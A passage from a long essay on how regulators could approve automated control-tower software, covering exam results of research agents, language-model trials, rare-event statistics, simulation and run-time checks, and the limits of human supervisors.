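| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Falcon passed coordination because its designers required every plan to meet the agreed exit conditions. Hawk at first failed to get three aircraft to their agreed levels. Its developers changed its rules to detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, and by August it was passing everything except safety.

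In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview for CANSO, the air navigation providers' trade body, Richard Cannon, who leads the research at NATS, blamed the first failures on a shortage of processing power. The team had shortened one agent's planning horizon so that it could keep up with the exam in real time, and the agent then struggled with long-term planning. The shortage can't be the whole explanation, because Hawk improved after its developers changed its logic. Where a shortage does explain a failure, an approver should not dismiss it as a technicality, because software that plans well only when it has extra time would not be prudent in a tower, where it might have ten seconds.

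### Maintaining separation and ensuring it

Both agents failed on safety, even though neither let two aircraft come too close in its exams. The assessor's comments on Hawk listed one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation. Students on the Basic course must meet that standard from the start, and they lose marks for relying on a later instruction to put things right.

For example, two airliners are flying towards each other at 480 knots each, 48 nautical miles apart. One is 2,000 feet below the other and wants to climb above it. They must stay at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, so the lower aircraft has to gain 3,000 feet before the gap shrinks to five miles, in about two minutes and 40 seconds. At 1,500 feet a minute the climb takes two minutes and they stay separated, but at 1,000 feet a minute it takes three and they lose separation.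 A controller who clears the whole climb straight away is relying on the aircraft to climb fast enough, or on having time to intervene if it does not. A controller who is ensuring separation clears it to 1,000 feet below the other aircraft and lets it continue once they have passed, which is safe at any rate of climb and even if the radio fails.

If the aircraft happened to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, only an examiner who asked about the slower climb would notice the difference. The exam therefore tests quite directly one part of prudence, which is allowing for what is unknown.

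It tests other parts much less well. The software sent its instructions as text in a fixed format, so it never had to catch a pilot's wrong readback, decide which of two urgent calls to make first, or work out what a confused pilot was asking for. The researchers could switch the wind off if an agent was not ready for it. Every aircraft had a working transponder, which reports its identity and height to radar. Even a full pass in Area Basic would have put Hawk only at the level of a trainee a few months into controller training, which NATS says takes around three years.

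The exam also covers en-route traffic, and its standard for ensuring separation does not transfer easily to a tower. Under the "reasonable assurance" rule, an American tower controller may clear an aircraft to land while a departing aircraft is still on the runway. If the departing aircraft then stops with a burst tyre and the radio fails, the arriving crew have permission to land on an occupied runway. Giving that clearance is ordinary good practice, but it did not ensure separation by the en-route standard.

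An examiner of tower software would therefore need to measure something else, such as how much time the software leaves for sending the arrival around. In the earlier example of one departure and one arrival, the controller had about 75 seconds to spare. An examiner could run that example dozens of times, with the departing crew taking up to two extra minutes, and record when the software acted. Software that sent the arrival around every time would be useless. If it always waited until the arrival was ten seconds from the threshold, it might never cause a collision in the simulator, but at an airport one blocked radio call could cause one. The examiner could also vary the visibility, since a crew in fog can't see the runway and so lose a last chance to save themselves.

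### Later agents and language models

No later version of Hawk or Falcon seems to have passed the whole exam. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), Procter, De Ath and colleagues asked controllers to watch both agents run a simulated sector and comment aloud. The controllers often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling, but not always because they took risks. Hawk treated one aircraft as a danger to another that it was overtaking by only 12 knots, which meant it would take five minutes to gain a mile. Hawk also kept steering an aircraft that the controllers would have returned to its own route. If this version resembled the one that had failed to ensure separation, simply making it more cautious would not have helped, because it was already being cautious about the wrong aircraft.

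Another Bluebird agent, Mallard, has a separation test built into its planning. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mallard simulates up to an hour of traffic before it commits to a plan. It repeats the simulation with different winds, with slow pilots, and with 15 minutes without further instructions. If two aircraft come too close in any of these versions, Mallard changes the part of the plan that caused the problem and simulates the whole sector again. If it cannot find a safe plan within a set number of changes, it falls back on separating the aircraft by height. This is a promising answer to Hawk's failure, but Mallard has resolved conflicts only in simplified scenarios, and it depends on aircraft following fixed routes. Kent and colleagues left its full assessment for later.

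Software that learns by trial and error learns to do whatever its designers reward. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, criticise an otherwise realistic earlier study for penalising only losses of separation. Its software could therefore adopt solutions that a controller would consider extremely unsafe, as long as the aircraft stayed separated. Their own agent must put aircraft on paths that stay five miles apart even if it gives no further instructions, but they have trained it with only one or two aircraft at a time. An approver should ask any supplier of learned software what the training penalised, because knowing this may help the approver predict how the software will fail.

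One test of language models came closer to a tower's work, but it was much looser. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) transcribed the radio calls of a light aircraft on a tour of San Francisco Bay, including its exchanges with ground and tower controllers. They gave the pilot's calls to nine models, which answered as the controller. A tenth model scored a selection of the better answers, with five as the top mark. The nine averaged about 4.1 for using callsigns properly and for brevity, but only 2.1 for giving the right instruction. A human expert who rescored 180 answers raised their average for correctness from 2.9 to 3.8, but still scored correctness lowest.

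The models' mistakes also accumulated. Under the most heavily scripted prompt, a model that had once replied with only "Roger" tended to keep doing so, and in one case it missed a required handover to the next controller. When the researchers replaced its earlier replies with the real controller's, it gave the handover correctly. Separate test questions would not reveal this weakness, so tower software needs to be tested in long sessions where its own earlier replies, including any mistakes, remain in the conversation.

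These results probably understate what a purpose-built system could do. The models had no radar, live weather or picture of the other traffic, so they sometimes lacked information they needed to answer correctly. Six of the nine were fairly small open models, and stronger models have appeared since. Delay may be less of an obstacle than it once seemed. The slowest model in the San Francisco test typically answered in under two seconds, although *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026), which concerns small drones, lists delay among the recurring problems of language models in air traffic research. The gap between how professional the answers sound and how good the decisions are is more worrying. People tend to trust a voice that sounds professional, so an examiner should score the decision separately from the words.

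### The arithmetic of rare events

Each agent's exam lasted 90 minutes in total, and even a perfect record over that time is weak evidence about the accident rate. Suppose accidents happen independently, at a constant rate of *p* per hour. The chance of seeing none in *n* hours is then e^(−*pn*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, an approver needs that chance to fall to 5%, which happens when *pn* is about 3. The approver therefore needs roughly 3/*p* accident-free hours.

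By this rule, 90 minutes without a loss of separation shows only that the software probably loses separation less than twice an hour. To show that accidents happen less than once in 10 million hours, an illustrative target, the approver would need the software to run for 30 million hours without one. A single tower open day and night would take about 3,400 years to reach that total. If one accident happened along the way, the requirement would rise to about 47 million hours, even if the accident were bad luck.

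A hundred towers could collect 30 million hours in 34 years, but only if they all used the same software and faced similar risks. After each significant update, it would be unclear whether the earlier hours still counted. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) gives the requirement for civil aircraft electronics as around one catastrophic fault in a billion. If that means one per billion hours, demonstrating it through operation alone would take more than 340,000 years at one site. To approve aircraft electronics, regulators instead rely heavily on evidence about how engineers designed and checked them.

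Counting less serious events makes the numbers more manageable, but not by enough. A runway incursion happens when an aircraft, vehicle or person is wrongly on a runway or in the protected zone around it. Kolomiiets (2026), in *Airport-level runway-incursion rates normalized by movements*, found 29.4 incursions per million takeoffs and landings at American airports with towers between 2008 and 2024. At that rate, the small airport imagined earlier, with 100 takeoffs and landings a day, would have about one a year. However, only nine of the 1,758 incursions in the FAA's official count for the 2024 fiscal year were in the two most severe categories. At that proportion, the airport would have a severe incursion about once in 180 years. The software would have to run there for roughly 550 years without a severe incursion to show with 95% confidence that it did better.

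Kolomiiets found almost no relation between how often an airport has incursions and how severe they are, with a rank correlation of −0.08. Many incursions also begin with a pilot's mistake, so they are weak evidence of how well the controller performs. An approver therefore can't conclude from a low number of minor incursions in a trial that serious ones are unlikely.

Failures to ensure separation are far more common, which makes them more useful to an examiner. Hawk had six in 90 minutes, or four an hour. If a later version had none in 3,000 hours of simulation, an approver could be 95% confident that its rate was below one in 1,000 hours in those conditions. The simulation would take 125 days in real time, or much less if it ran faster. No instructor could watch 3,000 hours, so somebody would have to write a program to recognise these failures and check its results against instructors'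 judgments. Nobody has measured how many of these failures occur for each accident. The evidence that they lead to accidents is controllers' professional experience, which is a good reason to require the standard but does not give an accident rate.

### Simulation, shadow running, proof and checking programs

A thousand simulators, each running traffic at 100 times normal speed, would cover 30 million hours in under two weeks. This would bound the accident rate only inside the simulator, which may leave out some causes of real accidents. For example, if simulated pilots receive every instruction perfectly, as text, the test will not include any misheard clearances.

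Simulation evidence is therefore only as good as the simulator. Bluebird uses a digital twin, a computer model of British airspace that combines recorded traffic, flight plans and weather with a model of how aircraft perform (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, 2026). The researchers tested it by feeding in clearances that trainees had given on the college's simulators and comparing the aircraft's paths in the two systems. The average horizontal error was about a quarter of a nautical mile or less. In each of the three exams, fewer than 8% of aircraft strayed by more than 2.5 miles or 500 feet, and the researchers examined those aircraft by hand. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) sets out the wider programme of checks. An error of a quarter of a mile matters little en route, where the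 minimum horizontal separation is five miles, but at a runway it is about 460 metres, or six seconds for an aircraft on approach, and could determine whether the runway is clear. A tower simulator would have to be much more precise, and it would also need to model vehicles, student pilots and fog realistically.

Shadow running tests the software on real traffic instead of invented traffic. The software receives live data and chooses clearances, but its instructions go only to simulated aircraft, while human controllers direct the real ones. Karp and Iannotta, in Aerospace America, described NATS's plan for such a trial in 2026 at its Swanwick centre, with data flowing out of the operations room but not back in. The researchers would compare the software with the controllers on duty. NATS does not seem to have published a result yet.

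Shadow running exposes the software to real traffic, which includes situations no designer thought to simulate. But if the software would have turned an aircraft left and the controller turns it right, the real aircraft goes right, and only the simulator can estimate what would have happened otherwise. After a few such disagreements, the software is controlling a largely simulated sector. Shadow running therefore works best as a test of single decisions, each made from the real situation at that moment. It also happens in real time, so establishing an accident rate would take as many centuries as it would in live operation. An approver could make better use of a shadow trial by having controllers review every serious disagreement without telling them which choice was the software's.

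Formal proof can cover every case at once, provided its premises are true. On Mallard's fixed routes, for example, parallel lanes lie seven miles apart. If each aircraft stays within one mile of its own lane, two aircraft in neighbouring lanes are always at least five miles apart. Testing could not establish that as firmly. But the navigation standard behind the one-mile figure requires that accuracy for only 95% of flight time, so the separation is guaranteed only if aircraft are more accurate than the standard requires. Proofs about software have the same limitation. They can establish that a program never clears an aircraft onto a runway that its records show as occupied, but not that the records are right. They also cannot establish that a program is prudent in general until somebody writes down precisely what prudence requires.

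A simpler program can also check the complicated one while it is working. The complex controller, which nobody can fully analyse, proposes actions, and a small program, which engineers fully understand, changes or blocks any action that would break a safety rule. Engineers then need to verify only the small program. Hobbs and Li call this run-time assurance and expected it to be the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced control systems.

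The best-known working example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter, which monitors the aircraft's path towards the ground and, if the pilot has not pulled up in time, rolls the wings level and climbs hard. Hobbs and Li credit it with saving 13 pilots since 2014. Its designers ranked preventing collisions below doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot, because pilots would switch off a system that took over needlessly. The example supports the use of checking programs more than the use of automated controllers, because the F-16's complicated controller is a human and the system that overrides the pilot contains no machine learning.

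In a tower, a checking program could block any takeoff clearance while the runway sensors showed something on the runway, because the aircraft can wait. A safe default is harder to find for two aircraft converging in the air, because blocking an instruction may leave them on a collision course. The checker also fails if it relies on the same faulty camera as the software it checks. A checker that enforces only the minimum distance would have passed all of Hawk's exam runs. To catch failures to ensure separation, it would need to predict slow climbs and lost radio calls as Mallard does, and the more it predicted, the harder it would be to prove correct.

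These methods can cover some of one another's gaps. Simulation can cover many cases, shadow running can show where the simulator is unrealistic, and a proven checker can rule out particular disasters whatever the main software does. An approver should still ask which assumptions the methods share. If they all depend on pilots hearing and following instructions, the evidence is weaker than the number of methods suggests. Europe's assurance rules for machine learning also govern how developers build and document the software.

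### Events that nobody planned for

Amy Pritchett, who gave the example of the doubtful landing gear, expects software to fail when something happens that its designers did not foresee. A speaker from NATS similarly wrote in 2020 that a machine can manage more information than a person "but not ambiguity", and that its answer to a new situation needs to be correct "100% of the time". Scientific American, by contrast, suggested in 2025 that towers might soon be ready for full automation, with humans intervening only in exceptional cases.

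An automated control tower shouldn't have to be perfect. A reader named Jonathan Hammond replied to the NATS article that nobody claims controllers or pilots are correct 100% of the time, and that aviation manages their mistakes with cross-checks and safety margins. The same methods could be used to manage software errors.

The concern about ambiguity is better supported. In the San Francisco test, some models that had seen a real controller mention the wind then mentioned it themselves, with invented figures. A careful person who did not know the wind would have checked. Bluebird's agents did not face ambiguous speech, so their results provide no evidence that software can cope with it. Hawk relies only on its rules, so in a situation they do not cover, it can only use the nearest rule that seems to apply.

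The same exam also proves less about software than about a trainee. A human student who passes has spent twenty years or more learning what smoke means, how frightened people talk and why a fuel truck might be in the wrong place, so the examiner can assume that knowledge and test only the new skill. Software could pass the same exam without this background. General-purpose language models have absorbed a good deal of it from text, but they are harder to predict than Hawk, and nobody has yet reported putting one through Machine Basic Training.

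However, a machine does not always have to understand an event to handle it safely. The F-16's system does not need to know whether the pilot has fainted, become disoriented or misread an instrument, because the same climb is the right response in each case. Ensuring separation between aircraft is similar. If two aircraft will stay apart for 15 minutes without further instructions, they are protected against a radio failure, a power cut in the tower or a software crash, even if no one has imagined the cause. This is probably the best available answer to the objection. But it assumes that aircraft carry on as instructed, and many of the dangerous surprises near a runway happen when they do not. A crew who lose cabin pressure will descend at once, through other aircraft's levels if necessary, and a student pilot may turn onto the wrong taxiway.

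An approver can test for such surprises, although doing so is expensive. Controllers who had no part in developing the software could write unusual exercises, keep them secret and use each one only once. The examiner would record whether the software handled the problem, passed it to a person in time, or carried on as though nothing had happened. Carrying on is the most dangerous outcome because nobody would know there was a problem.

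The 3/*p* rule applies here too. If the software never carried on regardless in 300 such exercises, the approver could be 95% confident that it would do so in fewer than 1% of similar cases. The imagined airport has about 180 exceptions a year, so that result would still allow almost two unnoticed exceptions a year. Reducing the bound to one in ten years would take 5,400 exercises, all different and all reasonably like the surprises that occur at real airports. A provider with fewer exercises could still make a case for using the software where an unnoticed exception would damage a wingtip, but not for takeoff and landing clearances, where it could kill everyone on board.

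## Giving the human supervisor a job that can be done

Even after demanding tests, tower software may fail to recognise an event and carry on as normal. Providers usually say that a supervisor will be watching and can step in. That makes the supervisor a safeguard, so an approver needs evidence that a person can do the job in the seconds available, including on a quiet night shift five years after the tower opens.

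### Why watching is harder than controlling

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that designers of industrial plants and aircraft cockpits automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the automation and taking over when it fails. She argued that people are badly suited to both tasks, and that automation makes them worse at taking over.

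The most obvious difficulty is keeping the supervisor's attention. Laboratory studies have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. A working controller has less trouble, because deciding whether to clear an aircraft requires looking at the runway. An alarm can alert the supervisor to a problem, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants tried to keep operators alert by making them fill in a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

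A supervisor who notices a problem may not know enough about the traffic to solve it. Plant operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, and controllers also watch and listen before relieving a colleague. This builds situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Much of that awareness consists of predictions and decisions the person has already made, so a supervisor who has made none has to work out the situation from raw traffic data.

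Skill also fades without use. Bainbridge pointed out that an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again, and will take over when something is wrong and the work is harder than usual. The first supervisors of an automated tower would be former controllers with long experience of directing traffic, but their successors would lack that experience. A good record in the early years would therefore be weak evidence of how well supervision would work later.

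Bainbridge's deepest objection was that a provider installs software because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, then asks a person to check its decisions. The supervisor cannot repeat the software's reasoning in real time, and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. If the software spaces arrivals more tightly than any controller would, the supervisor can't easily tell an efficient gap from a mistake. Bainbridge concluded that a computer under this kind of supervision has to work by methods, and at a speed, that the person can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient. In a tower, that could mean giving up some of the extra capacity the provider hoped to gain.

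### What experiments have found

Kessel and Wickens had sixteen people either steer a moving display by hand or monitor an autopilot steering it. At intervals the system began to respond differently to the controls. The people who were steering noticed these changes sooner and more accurately.

A similar effect appeared in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposal to let pilots keep their own separation from other aircraft while controllers monitor. The eighteen controllers who took part were worse at detecting conflicts when they monitored the traffic than when they controlled it. They also did worse in heavy traffic, so a supervisor would be weakest in busy periods, when a missed conflict leaves the least room to recover.

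*Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) reports a later pair of experiments in which experienced controllers used a tool that warned of conflicts between aircraft. The controllers performed better and had a lower workload when the tool was reliable, but when it was imperfect, they detected a particular conflict better without it. This overreliance is partly reasonable, since nobody would use a warning tool while checking everything it checks. But an approver cannot count the benefits measured with a reliable tool and also assume that the controller will make up for an unreliable one.

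Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) studied how people perform after automation fails. They gave people a navigation task with an expert system that did varying amounts of the deciding, then took the system away. People with low situation awareness then took longer to decide. They could often still report what was on the display, but had lost track of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the change from actively working on the problem to passively receiving an answer.

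Not every result supports keeping people busy. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes an experiment in which thirty people did a simulated control task at various levels of automation. Letting the computer carry out the actions helped during normal operation but slowed recovery after a failure. When the person had helped to generate the options, letting the computer choose between them was associated with better awareness and a lower workload. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* also found mixed evidence on intermediate levels of automation.

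Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people had poorer awareness and coped less well when it failed. These losses were greatest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing what to do. An automated tower makes such choices, unlike a tool that only detects an aircraft on the runway.

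In laboratory experiments, failures usually occur within an hour or two, and participants may suspect that one is coming. A tower supervisor might wait months for one, so these experiments could easily understate the problem. They also used older displays, and a better display might help. An approver would most want evidence from controllers supervising software that issues takeoff and landing clearances, but no published experiment seems to have tested this.

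### Fifty-one seconds

Suppose the software has cleared an airliner to land. A maintenance van drives onto the runway when the aircraft is two nautical miles away, flying at 140 knots, which leaves about 51 seconds before it arrives. The software does not react, but a separate warning system sounds an alarm, and the supervisor has to send the aircraft around.

Nobody seems to have measured how long a tower supervisor would need to understand the situation. The nearest figures come from highly automated cars. Schwarz cites data suggesting that drivers may need around 15 seconds to regain control and up to 40 seconds to stabilise the car completely. These figures are rough substitutes because a controller has better training than a driver but must understand several aircraft, and stabilising a car is a different task from understanding air traffic.

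The remaining times are easier to estimate. The International Civil Aviation Organization advises people on the radio to speak no faster than 100 words a minute. At that rate, a go-around instruction of about twelve words, including the callsign, one repetition and a request to acknowledge, takes seven seconds, and a six-word readback takes nearly four. Designers of airborne collision avoidance systems assume a pilot needs five seconds to start following a first alert, and certification rules for airliners allow eight seconds for the engines to deliver climb thrust.

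| Step | Quick recovery (seconds) | Slow recovery (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the alarm and understanding the traffic | 15 | 40 |
| Speaking the instruction | 7 | 7 |
| Hearing the readback | 4 | 4 |
| Pilot starting to respond | 5 | 5 |
| Engines reaching climb thrust | 8 | 8 |
| **Total** | **39** | **64** |
| **Left from 51 seconds** | **12** | **−13** |

The table is somewhat pessimistic, because a good crew will start to climb before reading back, and engines on a steady approach are usually not idling. Even if both steps took no time, the slow recovery would still take 52 seconds. The table also assumes that an alarm sounds and that the radio is free. Without an alarm, there is no dependable limit on how long the supervisor might take to notice.

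At 140 knots, the quick supervisor needs the alarm by the time the aircraft is about 1.5 miles out, and the slow one needs it by 2.5 miles. A controller who was already working the traffic and saw the van at once could still act when the aircraft was just under a mile away. Replacing that controller with a supervisor reduces the safety margin, even if the supervisor is the same person.

Other vetoes are weaker still. A crew can stop a takeoff for only about the first half-minute. The supervisor has to understand the problem and speak, and the pilot has to react, which together take 27 seconds in the quick case and 52 in the slow one. Both are too slow for a runway crossing, where only ten seconds are available. But if a route clearance given at the gate is wrong, the supervisor has minutes to veto it.

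Bainbridge argued that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. In a tower, that would mean an independent system able to order a go-around or block a takeoff without waiting for a person.

A designer can also give the supervisor more time. Software that plans ahead could show each takeoff clearance on the screen a minute before transmitting it. The supervisor could then cancel it before the crew heard anything, so no time would be needed for a radio call or the pilot's reaction. A minute would be enough even for the slow recovery. It would help less with hazards that appear after the clearance, such as the van, and the supervisor would lose that minute whenever the software changed its plan at the last moment.

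### What an effective supervisor needs

A supervisor needs more than time. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) draws on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science to list four conditions, all of which a person must meet to provide effective oversight.

They call the ability to change the outcome causal power, which rules out "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that does not work. A cancel button that takes effect after the aircraft has crossed the holding line is another. Epistemic access means having sufficient, though not perfect, knowledge of the situation, including what the software is doing, what the risks are and what each intervention would lead to.

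Self-control depends on the job as well as on sobriety and sleep. If a job is so dull that a normal person's mind will wander, Sterz and colleagues count the person as lacking self-control, because willpower would not prevent the wandering. The remaining condition, fitting intentions, requires the supervisor to want to reduce the risk. A supervisor whose bonus depends on punctuality has a reason to let a doubtful landing continue.

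Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also what make a person morally responsible. On their account, a supervisor who could not intervene is not responsible for the result. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a related effect in an experiment on drone oversight. Participants without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less, and saw a weaker link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants with one. This is evidence about feelings rather than performance, but a person who feels unconnected to the outcome may well watch less carefully.

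Accountability rules can also discourage supervisors from intervening. If supervisors must write a report each time they overrule the software, but never when they let it continue, some will hesitate in doubtful cases. A provider could avoid this by also asking supervisors to explain a random sample of cases where they did nothing.

Many controllers would prefer an active job to a well-designed passive one. IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machine System Group* (2024) objects to moving controllers from control to monitoring, and cites the psychologist Paul Fitts's 1951 advice that controllers' future roles should be "active rather than passive". *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) similarly draws on workshops and research on job design to recommend stimulating tasks, mastery of the work and autonomy.

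One way to keep a supervisor active is to have them choose a clearance before seeing the software's choice. Sterz and colleagues note that this can stop the software's answer from influencing the supervisor's judgement. But Bainbridge describes a study in which operators performed worse with computer help because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too. A supervisor could probably choose first for a sample of clearances in quiet traffic, but not for every clearance in a busy hour.

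By design, the four conditions don't specify how much power or knowledge is enough, so an approver has to set the numbers. In the landing example, a useful requirement would be that the alarm sounds while the aircraft is at least 2.5 miles out, or else that the system orders the go-around itself.

### Oversight away from the screen

Some errors happen too fast for the person on duty to catch, but leave a pattern that others can find later. *Keeping an Eye on AI* divides oversight into three layers on this basis. Real-time oversight stops or changes individual outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks for trends and then retrains or redesigns the software, or changes how people use it. Compliance oversight checks the operation against regulations and contracts, and can require corrections or suspend the system.

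At the runway crossing, for example, an engineer reviewing a month of records might find forty occasions when the software sent aircraft towards the holding line too fast, although all of them stopped. The engineer could then lower the taxi speed, which would give the supervisor more time each time after that. This layer needs people with time set aside for the work and the authority to change the software. A short-staffed provider will be tempted to leave it to supervisors between shifts.

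Systemic oversight can't prevent the first accident of a given kind if there are no warning signs, so it supports real-time protection but doesn't replace it.

The framework's worked example from air traffic control describes infeasible oversight as "almost unheard of" in the field. That may be true when controllers accept, change or reject a computer's recommendations, as they do in the example, but it is no reassurance about an automated tower, where clearances go out without anyone having to accept them. The example is more useful for its warning that oversight may fail because of heavy workload, or because controllers and their shift managers are unclear about which of them is responsible.

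### Whether a supervisor makes a flawed system look safe

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that these policies can do harm. Green examined 41 of them and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight required of them. The policies then give flawed systems unearned legitimacy, because officials can point to the human overseer whenever anyone questions the software.

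Suppose a control tower's software fails its safety assessment, and the provider proposes to run it anyway with a supervisor watching. The regulator might accept the lower standard because a licensed person is present. If that person can't intervene in time, the public has a less safe system than the regulator would have approved without a supervisor.

Sterz and colleagues accept much of the criticism but find the evidence more mixed. Operators have caught automation errors in some studies, and researchers have learned a good deal about what helps. In one method, the software produces a set of answers that has a known probability of containing the right one. If the set has only one answer, the software acts on it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. This improved accuracy on certain classification tasks. During a landing, though, a set containing both "continue" and "go around" would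 leave the supervisor to make the hardest decisions in the least time.

A better reply to Green is that aviation relies on cross-checks, and a fallible supervisor can add safety as one more check, provided the safety case doesn't overstate how many errors the supervisor catches. Suppose the software makes one serious error in 100,000 clearances and supervisors catch 80% of these errors in realistic tests. One serious error then gets through in every 500,000 clearances. A provider that assumed its supervisors would catch 99% would claim one in 10 million, understating the risk by a factor of twenty.

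Green proposed putting the burden of proof on the institution, which would have to show that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so. That seems right for towers, and it is stricter than a bare legal duty to provide human oversight, such as the EU's. Where the time budget leaves too little time for a veto, the provider should claim no benefit from the supervisor, and the software has to be safe enough on its own. Some proposals would fail that test, and removing the supervisor would not make them acceptable.

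### How many airports one person can supervise

Much of the saving from automation would come from letting one supervisor watch several small airports. The imagined airport has about 180 exceptions a year. Suppose each takes five minutes of a supervisor's attention, and the airport is open 16 hours a day. With three such airports, an exception at one would begin during an exception at another about three times a year. With ten airports, this would happen about 42 times a year, because the number of pairs of airports grows much faster than the number of airports.

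That calculation assumes exceptions are independent, and the worst ones often are not. On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests to remote workers to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service that evening.

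No single request was difficult. The company had set up the confirmation checks when its fleet was smaller, and it had enough staff for ordinary days but not for a single problem that affected many cars at once. A bank of fog, a failed data link or a faulty software update could affect a group of airports in the same way. The taxis could at least stop, but *Keeping an Eye on AI* notes that aircraft in flight "cannot be parked or paused".

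In the landing example, two simultaneous alarms are enough to overload one supervisor. Two airports each have an aircraft two miles out, and both alarms sound together. A quick supervisor takes 26 seconds to understand the first problem, give the instruction and hear the readback. Handling the second aircraft takes another 39 seconds, so the supervisor finishes 65 seconds after the alarms, but that aircraft reaches the runway after 51. A supervisor whose veto is part of the safety case for landings can therefore look after only one active runway. One person could reasonably supervise several airports for route clearances, or for landings if each airport has an independent system that orders go-arounds without the supervisor.

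A provider could also stagger traffic so that two airports never have aircraft close to landing at once. This would work for scheduled flights but less well for a flying school, and it would undo some of the gain in capacity.

### Manual control and surprise drills

Bainbridge's simplest suggestion for preserving skill was to let operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. At the imagined airport, an hour of manual control would include about six takeoffs and landings if traffic were evenly spread. The provider would have to choose a reasonably busy hour, because an hour without traffic would meet the requirement without giving the supervisor any practice.

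Manual practice adds risk if the software is safer than people. Suppose a person's risk of causing an accident is ten times the software's, and people control the traffic for two of the 16 hours each day. The average risk would be about 2.1 times that of the software alone, though still less than a quarter of a fully manual tower's. These figures are only illustrative, but a provider facing a similar gap might one day ask to drop the manual hours on safety grounds. It would be better to keep those hours and reverse the roles, so that the person issues clearances and the software warns of mistakes. An approver should be reluctant to let manual practice end altogether while the fallback still depends on people.

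Working with a tool also teaches people where it is weak. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed controllers in two British operations rooms and trainees in simulators, and spoke with 12 controllers and with college instructors. One controller said that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool flagged were never conflicts, and that the skill lay in "weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another thought a tool was right about 90% of the time, and had learned when to be careful by being caught out. Colleagues on the same watch, or shift pattern, passed such experience on to one another.

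Procter and Rouncefield conclude that a tool does not have to be perfect if controllers know its limits. This is encouraging for tools that assist controllers, but the controllers had learned those limits by using the tools on traffic they were controlling. A supervisor in an automated tower would have far fewer chances to compare their own judgement with the software's. A supervisor who worked alone or moved between airports would also lose much of the informal teaching. And each major update could change the limits, so an experienced supervisor might still expect weaknesses that no longer exist and be unaware of new ones.

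False alarms make it harder for a supervisor to learn. If the software makes a serious error once in 100,000 clearances and the alarm sounds needlessly once in 1,000, about 100 of every 101 alarms will be false, and the supervisor will learn from experience that the alarm is nearly always wrong.

Drills can supply the missing experience. Sterz and colleagues report that training people on a system's errors can help them spot such errors later. But Bainbridge warned against adding artificial failures to the working system, because operators would stop trusting it. It is safer to run drills in a simulator that uses recorded local traffic, while a colleague takes over the live position. Supervisors should not know when a drill is coming, and some sessions should contain no fault, so that supervisors don't learn to expect one whenever they enter the simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault,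 so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies and using rare events that the trainer knows about but the trainee does not.

The results would also provide the evidence that Green asks for. If 15 supervisors each did 12 drills a year and none missed a fault, an approver could be 95% confident that the group missed fewer than 2% of comparable faults. One supervisor's 12 successes would still be consistent with that person missing one fault in five. The provider should also record how long each person took, because those times could replace the figures for drivers now used in the time budget.

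### What the licence should certify

A controller's licence normally covers particular places as well as particular kinds of work. Some organisations have proposed a system-based licence, which would certify a controller to use a particular air traffic system. The system would supply the geography, procedures and traffic patterns, so controllers could move between airports with much less retraining. Supporters think this could help with staff shortages, and it would suit a centre supervising many automated towers.

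IFATCA adopted a provisional policy against system-based licences in 2024, and its *System-Based Licence Policy Review* (2025) proposed making the policy permanent. IFATCA objects to authorising controllers solely for the equipment they use, because this undervalues the skill and knowledge they need "in all possible situations". It also fears that controllers will become less proficient at resolving conflicts by hand and deciding under pressure, and wants them to be able to recognise when equipment is failing.

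IFATCA's argument is still a strong one for automated towers, even though IFATCA represents people whose jobs are harder to move or cut when licences are local. If local knowledge exists only in the software, the supervisor can't draw on it when the software fails, or when it is wrong but reports high confidence. A supervisor who knows that student pilots often miss a certain turning will look there before any alarm sounds.

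A supervisor licensed only for a particular airport may know it well but not know how its software behaves in fog. The licence for an automated tower should therefore cover both the airport and the software, and any update that changes how the software chooses clearances should require further training and a new check. This would limit how freely a provider could move supervisors between towers, and so reduce the savings.

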